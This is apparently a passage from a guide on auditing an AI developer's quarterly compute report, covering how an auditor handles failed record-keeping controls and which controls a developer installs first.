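Six administrators had write access to the accounting database all quarter, and nothing logged their edits. There is no sign that any of them misused that access. Nobody can create the missing log now, but the auditor can compare the database with records that the six could not edit, such as machine logs on a separate system.

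If the auditor picks 70 accelerator-hours at random and every job found in the machine logs is also in the database, they can be about 95% confident that missing jobs amount to less than 1.9 million accelerator-hours. The auditor would also trace recorded jobs back to the machines to look for invented or enlarged ones. If both tests find no problems, an unmodified conclusion on the total is defensible even though the control failed. A conclusion on the agents' share would need similar tests of the labels.

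If the six could also edit the machine logs, and no outside checkpoints exist, the auditor should disclaim an opinion. The developer's unused capacity could hide up to 6.16 million accelerator-hours, more than three times the material amount. Even if the auditor has found no error, that is not enough to support an opinion without evidence that could have revealed one.

### Someone changed the query without approval

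An unapproved change to the query code is usually the easiest failure to repair because a query reads the records without altering them. The auditor compares the two versions of the code and reruns the approved one. Suppose the approved version returns 38.6 million accelerator-hours, which is higher than the published figure because the changed version left out jobs shorter than five minutes. If the developer publishes the corrected total, the auditor can give an unmodified conclusion.

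The error of 0.6 million is not material by itself. If the developer refuses to correct it, the auditor has to add it to any other uncorrected errors, and another 1.3 million in the same direction would make the total materially wrong. If the auditor is also reporting on the controls, the finding that change control failed stands even if the developer corrects the total.

An unapproved change to the transfer program could permanently damage the records, because that program writes them. If it dropped restarted jobs in August and the scheduler has since deleted its own copies, fixing the program will not recover the missing records. The auditor would have to estimate the loss from machine logs, or modify the conclusion if the possible loss was material.

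### Logging began on day 22

The developer started its tamper-evident log on 22 July, so the log misses 21 of the quarter's 92 days, or 22.8%. The developer can add the scheduler's earlier records to the log, but an auditor cannot use the log to detect edits made to those records before the first checkpoint that covers them.

If the earlier records match machine logs that another team controlled, an unmodified conclusion is still possible. If the administrators could have edited every surviving record of those three weeks, about 8.7 million accelerator-hours are in doubt, or 23% of the total, assuming steady use. A qualified conclusion that excepts 1 to 21 July is then defensible, though another auditor might reasonably consider 23% a substantial proportion and disclaim a conclusion.

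The auditor can conclude less if the scheduler kept no job records before 22 July. Usage later in the quarter is not a reliable basis for estimating those first 21 days, because a large training run might have ended on 20 July. The chips could have supplied up to 10.08 million accelerator-hours in that time. If the records for the other 71 days show 29.3 million, the quarter's total could be between 29.3 million and 39.4 million. Unless other evidence narrows that range, the auditor should disclaim an opinion on the quarterly total.

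The developer could instead report the 71-day figure and ask the auditor for a conclusion on that. The report would have to state the dates clearly, and a regulator that asked for a full quarter might not accept it. ISAE 3000 also forbids the auditor to change the terms of the engagement partway through without reasonable justification, or to ignore evidence already obtained.

### The report left out a cluster

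Suppose an auditor learns from a cloud provider's bill that the developer rented 2,000 chips and left them out of its inventory. The scheduler records for those chips show 3.8 million accelerator-hours, so the true total is 41.8 million and the published total is about 9% too low. The agents' share would also change, to 27% if engineers ran everything on those chips or 36% if agents did.

The developer can correct the figures by adding the missing cluster, once the auditor has tested its records too. The auditor can then give an unmodified conclusion on the corrected figures. If the developer refuses to correct them, the auditor must give at least a qualified conclusion. An adverse conclusion would be easier to defend if the regulator wanted the report mainly to learn about large training runs and the missing cluster had hosted one. If the cluster's job records no longer exist, the auditor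 can still use the bill to establish that the missing use was at most 4.4 million accelerator-hours, and a qualified conclusion on the total may be enough.

The reason for the omission also matters. Staff may have forgotten a cluster that another department rented. But if managers hid it after stating in writing that they had disclosed everything, the auditor can no longer accept their other statements without corroboration. The auditor may then be right to disclaim an opinion or withdraw, even after learning exactly how many compute hours were missing.

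### Some jobs had no agent label

Suppose again that jobs totalling 1.9 million accelerator-hours have no agent label, and the query counts them as engineers' jobs. This doesn't change the total of 38.0 million accelerator-hours, so the auditor can give a separate, unmodified conclusion on that total.

The auditor may be able to assign many of the unlabelled jobs by matching them with the model server's log. Suppose this assigns 0.9 million accelerator-hours to agents and 0.6 million to engineers, and leaves 0.4 million unresolved. The agents' true share is then between 32.4% and 33.4%. If the developer publishes and explains that range, the auditor can defend an unmodified conclusion. If the developer still reports 30%, the figure is materially wrong, and the auditor would probably have to make the separate conclusion adverse because it covers only this share.

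If no other log survives, the auditor should disclaim an opinion on an exact figure of 30%, but could accept a range of 30% to 35% if that is precise enough to be useful to the regulator. If the blanks covered half of the developer's compute, the range would be too wide to be of much use.

### What to install first

A developer should start with whatever it cannot recreate later. ISAE 3000 notes that evidence may be unavailable because a company kept its documents too briefly or appointed the auditor too late. The developer should therefore appoint the auditor before the quarter begins and then work in roughly this order:

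1. **Records and labels.** Turn on chip tracking in the scheduler, give agents their own accounts, store the numbers that link requests to jobs, and stop automatic deletion. If the scheduler does not store a field on 1 July, the developer may never be able to fill it in.
2. **Outside checkpoints.** Send the auditor a signed hash of the exported records every day. Hourly checkpoints and several witnesses can come later.
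3. **Second writers.** Copy the machine logs to a system that the cluster's administrators cannot edit. Ask cloud providers how long they keep usage records, and arrange for them to keep the relevant ones until the audit ends.
4. **Access controls.** Limit and log access to the database, the signing key and the list of agents' accounts.
5. **Change controls.** Begin with the programs that write records, such as the transfer program, the harness and the logging software. The query can wait because the auditor can rerun it.
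6. **Hardware attestation.** Add this once someone has reviewed the logging program, since proof that an unreviewed program ran is of little use.

The developer should start on access controls early because other controls depend on them, but sorting out every administrator's permissions may take months. A daily hash is much simpler to set up, and it limits what people with too much access can do in the meantime.

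The developer could also produce a trial report for June. If staff found a missing cluster or blank labels, they could fix the problem before 1 July, when the records start to count.
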